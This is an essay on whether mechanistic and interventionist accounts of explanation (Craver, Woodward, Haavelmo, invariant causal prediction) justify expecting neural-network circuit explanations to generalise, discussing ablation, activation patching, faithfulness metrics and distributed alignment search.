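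Craver's test is called mutual manipulability. As Craver, Glennan and Povich restate it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), a part of a system belongs to the mechanism if some change to the part's activity changes what the whole system does, and some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity. For the worm, a researcher might silence a touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, then tap the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires. Craver counts the part as irrelevant if neither kind of change has any effect, and the test is inconclusive if only one does.

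The test helps exclude misleading correlations. MRI scanners detect changes in blood flow in the brain when people perform mental tasks, but this correlation does not make the changes part of the mechanism for those tasks. Craver would exclude them by asking whether altering the blood flow alters performance.

Both kinds of change must occur "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". A neuron that passes the test therefore belongs to the mechanism for reversing in those conditions, but it might do nothing when the worm reverses for some other reason.

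### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Woodward requires an intervention on one variable to affect a second only through the first. In 2016, Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that no intervention on a whole can meet this requirement with respect to the parts that make it up. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops and their tissue collapses.

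These events make up the movement, so the movement cannot change unless at least one of them changes. Whatever causes the movement therefore also causes a change in the cells. Most mechanists deny that a whole causes changes in its own parts, so the touch must affect the cells by a route that does not go through the movement. This disqualifies the touch as an intervention on the movement with respect to the cells. The same reasoning applies to any other whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter read mutual manipulability as a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one, and on that reading nothing is a component of a mechanism.

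Bert Leuridan suggested accepting that wholes and their parts cause each other. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that causes and effects overlap in time and that causation is circular. Baumgartner and Gebharter prefer to amend Woodward's definitions and treat the difficulty as evidence. If a part and a whole are mutually manipulable in the amended sense, and interventions on the whole are always "fat-handed" (they change the parts as well), the best explanation may be that the parts make up the whole.

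Craver and colleagues answer that experimenters do not have to intervene on the whole. A tap on the worm's head intervenes on the start of a process that ends with the worm moving backward, and the neuron is a component if it lies causally between the two. They replace the old test with three experiments. In the first, the researcher starts the process while blocking the neuron, to see whether the movement fails or changes. In the second, the researcher stimulates the neuron directly, to see whether the worm moves. In the third, the researcher taps the head and checks that the neuron fires as the worm reverses.

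They also require the neuron's activity to be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, across the experiments. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and firing much too fast can kill the neuron. It doesn't follow that brushing the worm's head can kill the neuron, because the two firing rates differ. An experiment that pushes a part far outside its usual range may reveal a real causal link that plays no role in the phenomenon.

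Craver and colleagues acknowledge that parts can also belong to a mechanism without passing the new test. Removing one kidney may not change the composition of a person's blood, because the other takes over, just as backup heads in GPT-2 small took over from the Name Mover Heads. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal crank in place is necessary for riding, but stimulating it can't make the bicycle go.

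Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think this reply gives up what made the original idea interesting. Tapping the worm changes the input to its behaviour, whereas changing the behaviour itself would mean changing how the worm responds to taps, for instance by rewiring its brain. The new test therefore finds only ordinary causes along a path. It also cannot show that something is not a component, since a component can fail the test. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* agrees that the revision avoids the incoherence by reducing the relation between part and whole to a causal one.

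I think these criticisms are right about the original aim, but they are less of a problem for research on circuits, where people mostly want to know whether a component lies on a causal path from the text to the model's answer.

### Activities or counterfactuals?

Craver also committed himself to counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different, when he adopted Woodward's account. Other mechanists, such as Jim Bogen and Machamer, hold that causes are activities that actually produce their effects, and that what might have happened in other circumstances is irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), critics of the counterfactual approach also find it hard to say what makes the relevant counterfactuals true. Stathis Psillos, on the other side, has complained that those who rely on activities do not explain what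 an activity is.

Ioannidis and Psillos, in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws*, argue that mechanisms depend on laws or counterfactuals, not the other way round. The parts of a mechanism interact, so an account of mechanisms has to include an account of interaction. If interacting means making a difference, the account contains a counterfactual, because A makes a difference to B only if B would have been different without A. One could try to explain this counterfactual by a smaller mechanism inside the first, but its parts interact too. They conclude that some laws and counterfactuals must be basic, with no mechanism behind them.

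They find the same dependence in Salmon's work. Salmon tried to define a causal process as one that can carry a mark, as a car carries a dent. But the shadow of a dented car also carries the dent, and a shadow is not a causal process. Salmon therefore added the requirement that the process would have stayed as it was if nothing had marked it, which is a counterfactual.

In the 2000 paper, Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions of activities support counterfactuals. Their example is a stretch of DNA. If one base were different and the cell's machinery for making proteins "operated as usual", the resulting protein would bind more tightly. The example assumes that the machinery operates as usual, which is often what is in doubt in a new situation.

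A forecast about an untested input is a claim about what would happen, so anyone who makes one needs a counterfactual. Those who favour activities could get it from what scientists already know about the activity. For example, chemists have studied hydrogen bonding in many substances besides DNA and know a good deal about when the bonds break. Such knowledge helps much less with an attention head that "copies names", because researchers identified that activity by watching the head process particular sentences.

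In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright gives a reason to still pay attention to the parts. She thinks equations that hold under intervention can describe the regularities a mechanism produces, but are poorly suited to describing the arrangement of parts responsible for them. Her example is a camping torch that lights when someone cranks the handle, but only if the battery is low. She always checks the battery before a trip, so nobody ever cranks the handle. There is no regularity to observe, but cranking would still produce light if the battery were low. Someone who took the torch apart and understood its components could discover this without waiting for the battery to run down.

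### How far does the regularity reach?

The torch is a favourable case, because engineers know how batteries and generators behave in many other devices. Neither the 2000 definition nor MECH guarantees knowledge of that kind. Machamer and colleagues discuss how widely a mechanism applies, which they call its scope. They call an abstract description such as DNA → RNA → protein a "mechanism schema". Given the order of the bases in a gene, a biologist can use this schema to predict the order of the amino acids in the protein. It holds for most protein synthesis in most species, but in some viruses the schema is RNA → protein, and in others RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. The viral schemas are just as abstract as the usual one but far narrower in scope, which nobody could work out from the arrows. Philosophers who want to say when a finding applies to another system, as Daniel Steel does, have to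 add a theory of extrapolation.

Regularity "under the same conditions" helps even less with a neural network, because a new input changes the conditions. In the nerve cell, the arriving signal is part of the set-up, and the text given to a language model plays a similar role. A researcher who expects a circuit to work the same way on a new kind of text needs some reason to think the differences between the texts do not matter.

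MECH supports more ambitious predictions, as the mutant bacteria show. But the invariance it requires of each part can be narrow, so a prediction about the whole system can fail if just one part leaves its domain of invariance. More recent definitions require even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely adopted "minimal" definition, in which a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition doesn't require modularity, and it drops regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. A circuit could therefore be a mechanism in this sense even if it never worked the same way again.

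Machamer and colleagues also consider what scientists should do when a prediction from a mechanism fails. If the experiment was sound, the scientists may have been wrong about the set-up conditions. They may need to revise or abandon the mechanism only if correcting those assumptions doesn't resolve the problem. This is sensible advice for biologists who want to find out how something works. A developer whose circuit explanation failed on new inputs could also blame the set-up conditions, and might be right, but needed to know about those conditions before relying on the prediction.

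## Why expect causal explanations to hold where fits to behaviour fail?

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo tried to explain why a simple relationship found in past data can break down when economists use it to make a forecast. His explanation is a good starting point for the view that causal explanations extrapolate better than behavioural fits.

### The car on a flat road

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, imagines someone testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tester records the car's maximum speed for each position of the gas pedal and derives a very accurate formula linking the two. A driver might need nothing more to keep the car at a chosen speed. But Haavelmo would not advise anyone who wanted to understand cars to spend time on such a formula. It does not explain the car's inner mechanism, and it could fail as soon as any working part changes.

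Haavelmo says the formula has little "autonomy", because it holds only while many other relationships hold too, and some of those may not last. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy with respect to the car, because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others. If the clutch wears out, the tester's formula will give the wrong speed, but fuel will burn in the engine as before. A mechanic who understands both parts can predict that the car will be slower than the formula implies.

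Haavelmo defines autonomy using the set Ω of all the structures that an economy might realistically have. The structures that satisfy a given relationship A form a subset ω_A. The larger ω_A is compared with Ω, the more autonomous A is.

He also explains why the tester could not have found the formula's limits by fitting it more carefully. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Its factual influence is how much it contributes to the variation in a particular set of data. A slope in the road has a large potential influence on a car's speed, but it had no factual influence in these tests because the road was flat. No analysis of the test results could show that slope matters. Someone who knows that the engine has to lift the car's weight up a hill can work out that slope matters without testing the car on one.

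In Haavelmo's account, an autonomous relationship may not last, because autonomy concerns hypothetical changes, while persistence depends on which changes actually occur. A very autonomous relationship can therefore fail sooner than a fragile one that nothing disturbs. Autonomy and persistence go together only if economists manage to find relationships that survive the changes most likely to happen, and he calls finding them "an art".

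Woodward makes a related argument in *Mechanistic Explanation*. Suppose an input I affects an output O through two intermediate steps, I → X₁ → X₂ → O. Unless something else compensates, the overall relationship between I and O holds only when all three links hold. If each link fails in a different 10% of new conditions, the overall relationship holds in only 70% of them. Woodward's example is a comic machine in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book, by way of a golf ball, a toy bus and a mousetrap. Cutting the string that releases the bus stops the page from turning, but if someone then pushes the bus down its ramp, the rest of the machine works as usual. Someone who had only watched the handle and the page could not have predicted either result.

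### Deeper explanations

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, work out in detail the view that an explanation is deeper if its causal generalization holds under a wider range of interventions. They start with a shallow example, a formula for the height of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here Y is the plant's height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertilizer and U the effect of unknown factors. If the formula correctly describes how the height would respond to some changes in water and fertilizer, it explains the height, though not very deeply. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain it more deeply because the theory should still hold where the formula fails.

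One way to deepen an explanation is to describe its variables more finely. The formula uses the total amount of water, but pouring all of it on the plant on the last day of the growing season will not make the plant much taller. A formula with a separate variable for each week's water would hold under more interventions.

Hitchcock and Woodward think the most fundamental way to make a generalization hold more widely is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a drop in metres to the time in seconds. On Earth, it correctly gives two seconds for a fall of 19.6 metres. On Mars the same fall takes about three and a quarter seconds, but the formula still gives two. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they give the right time on both planets. Like the slope of Haavelmo's road, the planet's mass does not vary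 in the original data, so a formula fitted to those data leaves it out.

Hitchcock and Woodward also rule out formulas that merely pass through the tested points. Suppose someone tests Galileo's law, h = at², only at the heights h₀, h₁, …, hₙ. The formula h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at² passes every test, because one of the brackets is zero at each tested height, but it is wrong at nearly every other height. They deny that this formula explains anything, because an explanatory relationship must hold for all values close to the actual one. This requirement excludes some bad fits, but it restricts very little how a relationship behaves at inputs far from the tested ones.

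A deeper explanation can also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, generalizations built directly from data are often more accurate within their own domains than deeper theories. Nancy Cartwright has argued the same about physics, where applying a fundamental law to a real system usually means idealising and approximating. So a circuit explanation could be less accurate than a good behavioural fit on ordinary inputs and still be more accurate on unusual ones.

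### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians have a more exact version of the argument. Suppose that X causes Y, with Y = 2X, and that Y affects Z. In the training data Z always equals Y, so the rules "double X" and "copy Z" both predict Y perfectly. Now suppose something changes the way Z arises, so that Z = Y + 3. If X is 5, then Y is 10 and Z is 13. Doubling X still gives the right answer, but copying Z gives one that is 3 too high.

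More data from the original setting would not have helped anyone choose between the rules, and could even have favoured the wrong one. If Y had also varied for reasons unrelated to X, copying Z would still have been perfect in training, while doubling X would have made small errors.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several settings, which they call environments, to find the causes of Y. In the simplest case of a single cause, they assume that

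Yᵉ = μ + γXᵉ + εᵉ

where e labels the environment and ε is random error. The constants μ and γ and the distribution of ε must be the same in every environment, and the error must be independent of X, but X itself may have any distribution. The method tests every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, to see whether an equation of this kind fits all the environments. It then keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

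In the example, let X be 1, 2 or 3 in the first environment and 4, 5 or 6 in the second, where Z = Y + 3. Copying Z gives no error in the first environment and an error of 3 in the second, so Z alone fails as a predictor. The empty set fails too, because Y is between 2 and 6 in one environment and between 8 and 12 in the other. X passes both alone and together with Z, so it is in every passing set and the method identifies it as a cause. With only the first environment, X and Z would each have passed alone, so no variable would have been in every passing set and the method would not have identified a cause.

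Peters and colleagues also illustrate the idea with data from experiments that disabled genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in the experimental data than in ordinary observations. But at any given level of activity of another gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity did not differ significantly between the two sets of data. Other pairs of genes did not show this invariance.

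Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y pass the test if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. They also extend the result to some cases with hidden variables. A set that leaves out some direct causes, or replaces them with indirect ones, may fail the test.

The condition about Y matters most for extrapolation. Suppose the change affects how X produces Y, so that Y = 3X, while Z still equals Y. If X is 5, Y and Z are both 15, so copying Z gives the right answer, while doubling X gives 10. A causal rule therefore has the advantage when the change affects something other than the causal relationship itself. We can't tell from the mathematics whether any particular change will be of this kind.

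### Rules about behaviour can be causal too

A relationship can pass Woodward's test without describing anything inside the system, as the gas law does. So the difference between a behavioural fit and a circuit explanation need not match the difference between the rule that copies Z and the rule that doubles X. *Explanatory Depth (2022)* defends an account on which explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it.

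A network's input is also a cause of its output, and researchers can change it freely. They can take thousands of sentences about Mary and John, replace a randomly chosen name in each and record how the logits change. A rule inferred from this experiment may well be invariant, even though it uses only inputs and outputs. Copying Z to predict Y fails because Z is an effect of Y, and an experimenter who could set Z would discover that Y did not respond without having to look inside the system.

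A model fitted to data can still be causal. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of electrical signals in nerve cells. They partly fitted it to experimental data and made some false assumptions about the mechanism. *Causes without Mechanisms (2022)* argues that the model is still explanatory because its generalizations are invariant and it is modular in Woodward's sense.

Philosophers often call rules like the gas law phenomenological laws, and they have argued over whether such laws explain anything. Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that people use the phrase for very different things. Some phenomenological laws only record a correlation, such as the regular alternation of low and high tides. Preventing a low tide without changing anything else would not prevent the next high tide. The gas law is different because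 heating a gas makes it expand, even though facts about molecules explain why.

Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla have both criticised mechanists for refusing to count laws of this second sort as explanations. *Explanation in Neurobiology* (Woodward 2014, published as a book chapter in 2017) defends explanations that are not mechanistic, including models of how people retrieve a whole memory from a partial cue. These models leave out many details about neurons, but Woodward thinks they explain if they "accurately capture the dependency relations in real neural structures". Rescorla makes a similar case for Bayesian models of perception, in which what a person sees depends on the light reaching the eye and on prior expectations. One can use such a model to work out how the person's perception would have differed if the light or the expectations had been different, without knowing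 anything about the neurons involved.

Siegel and Craver reply that these critics have confused two requests for explanation. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped, and Siegel and Craver say that mechanists like Craver, who accept Woodward's account of causes, have no reason to deny this. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates that fact, and a good answer has to describe the molecules.

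This reply settles most of the dispute. It may be slightly unfair to the critics, since Craver had earlier called models that leave out the mechanism "complete black boxes", and Siegel and Craver acknowledge that some other mechanists encouraged the idea that the two accounts compete. Woodward also thinks that describing the intermediate steps explains more deeply why an input-output relationship holds. On either account, then, an invariant rule about inputs and outputs can explain why a network gave a particular answer, but not why the network follows that rule.

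### What internal detail adds

Knowing why a rule holds can help someone predict where it will stop holding. Unlike the parts of Haavelmo's car, a neural network's weights do not wear out or change after training, so the exact relationship between input and output stays the same unless someone retrains or alters the model. A simplified description of that relationship can still fail on a new input, and a circuit explanation is one such description.

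A new input is therefore more like the hill than the worn clutch, because it may bring in a factor that never varied in the tests. Studying the internals helps if it reveals that factor. For example, after Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small detects duplicate names, they wrote sentences in which both names recurred. Studying the internals helps much less if researchers found and tested the circuit on the same narrow range of inputs as the behavioural rule, because the circuit may leave out the same factor.

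Internal detail can also mislead. A relationship derived from several others may continue to hold for some other reason after one of them has failed, so Haavelmo goes too far when he writes that it never has more autonomy than they do. Woodward calls his own argument about chains defeasible and gives biological examples where it fails. Certain bacteria, for instance, adjust to the amount of an attractive chemical around them, so that their movements no longer depend on how much of it there is. In one model, this adjustment requires a precise balance of chemical quantities, including the level of the enzyme CheR. In another, which experiments support, it works over a wide range of enzyme levels. Someone who trusted the first model would have wrongly predicted that bacteria with an unusual level of CheR could not adjust, while someone who knew nothing about the enzyme and expected the usual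 behaviour would have been right.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a similar case. Someone relying on a circuit diagram that omitted them would have wrongly predicted that the model fails without its Name Mover Heads. Woodward suggests that when a system's overall behaviour is steadier than the links in a diagram of it, the diagram may omit something important. If distinct backup parts provide the compensation, researchers can find them by disabling the main part while varying the suspected backup. In other systems, many factors constantly adjust to one another, and explaining the behaviour part by part may not work well.

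### Relations in the world and relations in the network

Invariant causal prediction is about causes in the world, such as the effect of X on Y, while a circuit explanation is about causes inside a network. The two are easy to confuse because a network that predicts Y contains causal relationships of its own.

Suppose engineers train a network to predict Y from X and Z in the original setting, and it learns to copy Z. The relationship between the Z input and the network's output might be invariant under every intervention anyone tries. If someone sets Z to 13, the network outputs 13, but in the new setting that prediction of Y is wrong by 3. A correct explanation of the circuit would predict the output of 13. Predicting that this output will be a mistake also requires knowing that Z no longer equals Y.

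The reverse can also happen. A network might use X, the real cause, but have learned to double it only for values between 1 and 10. If X is 50, the relationship in the world still holds and Y is 100, but the network may output something else.

Warnings that machine-learning models confuse correlation with causation are usually about causes in the world, not causes inside the model. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns which genetic markers go with a disease without learning whether they cause it. Such a model could recommend bad treatments, but that does not imply that anything inside it is unstable. It might respond to a marker in the same way in a population where the marker has nothing to do with the disease. Similarly, the image model CLIP may have been processing written words normally when a paper label led it to misclassify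 an apple.

To apply the method of Peters and colleagues to a circuit, a researcher would have to treat the network's output as Y and internal activations as the possible predictors. In one way this is easier than studying genes, because researchers can record every activation, so no cause inside the network has to stay hidden. But a circuit leaves out most of the network, and if any omitted component directly affects the output, the relationship between the circuit and the output may change across environments. Researchers can detect this only if their environments differ enough to make those components matter. Sentences from 15 similar templates, like those Wang and colleagues used, amount to little more than a single environment.

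## Do experiments on network components count as interventions?

A neural network looks like an ideal subject for Woodward's account. Researchers can set any activation to an exact value, leave every weight unchanged and repeat the run as often as they like. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that this makes it possible to study networks with a rigor that isn't possible for human brains. In a drug trial, as Woodward points out, experimenters can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it, so they have to compare groups. With a network, researchers can run the same sentence with and without replacing a component's activation, so any difference in the output must come from the replacement.

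Whether the replacement counts as an intervention depends on what the researchers say they have changed. It changes the activation, but they usually want a conclusion about something narrower, such as the information about which name occurs twice.

### Four ways to replace an activation

To simplify, suppose a component's activation is a single number. It is 7 when a sentence repeats the first of two names and 5 when it repeats the second. Sentences with three different names give values between 5.5 and 6.5, which average 6. Later components use the difference between 7 and 5 to choose a name, but they also need a value of roughly 6 to output a name at all. The researchers run the network on a sentence that repeats the first name, so the activation would normally be 7.

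Zero ablation changes the 7 to 0, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Let X be the whole activation and Y the logit difference. The edit is the only cause of the change in X (M1), and anyone who thinks the component helps choose the name will predict a change in Y (M2). The edit affects Y only through X (M3). Because the two runs are otherwise the same, no other cause of Y changes along with the edit (M4). But if X is only the information about which name occurs twice, zero ablation violates M3, because it also removes the activation's usual level of about 6, which affects the output by a separate route.

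Mean ablation changes the 7 to 6. This removes the information about the names but keeps the usual level, so it satisfies M1 and M3 even for the narrower X. It also makes the prediction that M2 requires more definite, since the component should now favour neither name. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate average for each sentence template, so the replacement value depends on the template, which also influences the output in other ways. M4 therefore holds when researchers compare two runs of the same sentence, but might not if they compared ablated runs of one template with ordinary runs of another. The average may also be a value that the component never produces. An activation is a long list of numbers, and if its usual values formed a ring, their average would lie in the empty middle.

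Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another sentence, for example 5.7 from a randomly chosen sentence with three different names. The component actually produces this value, and the random choice serves the same purpose as the random number generator in Woodward's barometer experiment, so M4 holds. M2 and M3 hold as they do for mean ablation, provided the other sentence differs only in its names.

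However, M1 can fail if the information is the same in every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) discusses a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its designers compiled it from a known program instead of training it. The model uses one of its connections only to get each character's position, which does not vary between texts. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which shows that the connection is needed.

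Activation patching copies in the activation from a sentence the researchers chose for its contrast, here the value 5 from a sentence that repeats the second name. Miller and colleagues treat patching and resample ablation as the same operation, and mechanically they are, but they differ with respect to M2. If the component determines which name the network avoids, patching should make the network switch to the other name, which is a much riskier prediction than a drop in performance. M1 and M4 hold as before, but M3 again requires the two sentences to differ only in the relevant respect. If the second sentence is also in another language, the copied activation may affect the answer for that reason.

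M3 also depends on the route the researchers have in mind. Suppose they claim that head A affects the answer by sending information to head B. Replacing A's output changes what every later component receives, so some of the effect may bypass B. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a claim about connections by replacing only what one component receives from another.

Some variables are hard to change separately by any of these methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron responds both to French text and to the names of rivers, changing its activation changes both signals. The edit is an intervention on the neuron, but it violates M3 as an intervention on either concept. The same is true of a direction in the residual stream that carries several features.

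### How much the choice matters

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that measured faithfulness depends strongly on such choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect object circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study.

Ablating connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores. The median score was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues also distinguished between positions in the sentence, the method that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues describe. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Scores were higher when the average was calculated from more sentences.

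The scores also varied greatly between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives a faithfulness of 98%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%.

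Some of this variation comes from how researchers summarise their results, but some reflects different questions about the network. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that for granted and want to know how the model chooses between names. On Woodward's account these are two what-if-things-had-been-different questions, with no reason to expect the same answer to both. A claim that a head "matters" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what would replace its activation.

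### Activations that the network never produces

Later work examined the replacement values. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. One method adds the average difference between two kinds of activation, another replaces an activation with a simplified reconstruction, and the third swaps part of an activation after rotating it. They used the Earth Mover's Distance to measure how far the edited activations were from natural ones. This is roughly the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, the distance was greater than that between two sets of natural activations.

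Geometry makes such divergence hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. If researchers combine the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the axes. Copying a head's entire activation gives that head a natural value, but its combination with the other heads' values may still be new.

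Many conclusions still hold when an activation is unnatural, provided the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is more worrying if the unnatural activation triggers a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which a small network adds up the activations of three units and outputs "A" if the total is above zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to a B input changes the output to "A", as researchers would expect. But for one of the two B inputs, the only unit active after this addition is the third, which no natural input activates.

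The same edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network also receives a context signal and can give a third answer, "C". After the edit, the network answers "A" when the signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the edit, no signal below 1 would produce "C". Researchers who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this effect.

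The edit in the three-unit example meets all four conditions for an intervention on the activation. *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, an online guide to a set of circuit tests, argues that setting an activation to zero may trigger unusual effects in later layers, and that these effects amount to a confounding path. But M3 makes an exception for anything that lies between X and Y, as the later layers do. The edit shows what the network would do with that activation, but not how the network normally recognises A inputs.

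Craver and colleagues apply a rule about overlapping ranges to the roundworm, and that rule is more useful here. By that rule, an edit that pushes an activation far outside its usual range is poor evidence about the component's normal role, even if the edit counts as an intervention.

### Can researchers test for invariance directly?

*A04 — Woodward Interventionism* also describes a test for invariance. Researchers add random noise to a component's activation at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the activation's usual standard deviation, and record how much the logit difference falls each time. According to the guide, a smooth, steady decline satisfies Woodward's criterion, while a sudden threshold or a reversal is a sign that the causal relationship is fragile or confounded.

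This is better than relying on a single replacement value, but smoothness is not the same as invariance. An invariant causal generalization may describe a threshold. Grant and colleagues give the example of a part of an activation that affects the output only through its sign. The output jumps when that part crosses zero, yet "the output depends on the sign" could hold under every change. A smooth decline may show only that more noise does more damage. To test invariance properly, researchers would have to state beforehand how the output should respond to each new value.

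The noise test changes one component's activation while keeping the sentences fixed, and the guide's sample command uses 40 sentences. At the greatest noise strength, if the activation were a single number, about 62% of the random changes would exceed two of its usual standard deviations. Many of these changes may produce activations that no sentence would. Passing the test is therefore evidence about large disturbances to a component on familiar sentences.

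Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use "invariant" for a different kind of stability. They hold that an interpretation of a network should stay the same when someone ablates components outside the circuit. They use this idea to make variants of a network, then check whether the variants' activations resemble another network's. They tested two model families on the indirect object task. The average score was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

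For Woodward, the components outside the circuit are background conditions. A circuit explanation's stability when these components change is valuable, but it can't replace interventions on the variables in the explanation. Neither changing the outside components nor intervening on those variables tests the circuit on different kinds of text.

### Interventions on high-level variables

Researchers often want to intervene on something easier to understand than an activation. They begin with a high-level causal model, a small diagram of variables that may describe what the network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this approach. A network implements an algorithm if the two behave the same way under matching interventions. This match may not be apparent from the weights.

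To illustrate the test, suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if the items match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. In the proposed algorithm, a variable L records whether the first pair matches. For the input A A B C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, the first pair doesn't match, so L is false. Putting that value of L into the algorithm's run on A A B C changes the answer to "yes", because neither pair then counts as matching.

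In an interchange intervention, researchers do the same to the network. They run it on D E F F, store the activation that supposedly encodes L, and copy it into the run on A A B C. If the network now outputs "yes", its output matches the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the two outputs match. These experiments satisfy M2 very well because the algorithm predicts a particular output for each swap.

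The difficulty is finding the activation that encodes L, since it may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a rotation W of a layer's activations so that a few of the new coordinates encode the variable. If h is the activation on the original input, h′ the activation on the other input, and D a matrix that picks out the chosen coordinates, then the edited activation is

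ĥ = W⁻¹[(1 − D)Wh + DWh′]

The computer rotates both activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run. It then adjusts W, but not the network's own weights, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers measure accuracy on swaps they did not use for this adjustment.

Nobody can change L without changing the activations that make it up, so the objection about wholes and parts applies here, but the test needs only L's effect on the answer. M3 is harder to satisfy because the search looks for coordinates that produce the right answers, and these may carry information besides L. The search also reverses the usual order of an experiment. In the barometer case, the experimenter knows what a dial is before nailing it in place, whereas here the search chooses the variable because changing it gives the expected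 result.

This freedom can make the test empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map instead of just a rotation, then every algorithm for a task matches every network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
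- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, this works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

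Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They compared Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, in which one variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained networks with random weights on 100% of the test swaps, even though those networks could not identify indirect objects. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's own performance more closely.

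This seems to favour rotations, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify the preference. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that rotations can also learn part of the task. A better safeguard may be to test the map on different material. When Sutter and colleagues learned the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, a problem that ordinary test swaps with familiar names had not exposed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a map learned from some examples may still fail on others.

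Even rotations can produce unnatural activations, and Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the high-level variables. During the search, they penalise edited activations that are far from this average. In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing accuracy.

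They also tried a version of the penalty in place of the usual goal of matching the algorithm's answers, using artificial data in ten classes. The distance along the relevant dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 under the usual goal, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7%. The penalty also gave better results when they learned the map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 maps, differences in distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. These results are encouraging, but the data were very simple. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not rule out silent pathways, and they have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful.

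### Do backup heads break modularity?

Ablating one head does not change any other head's weights, so each of the others still computes the same function of its input from the residual stream. Researchers could also permanently rewrite one head's weights without changing the others. A network is therefore about as modular as a system can be at the level of its equations.

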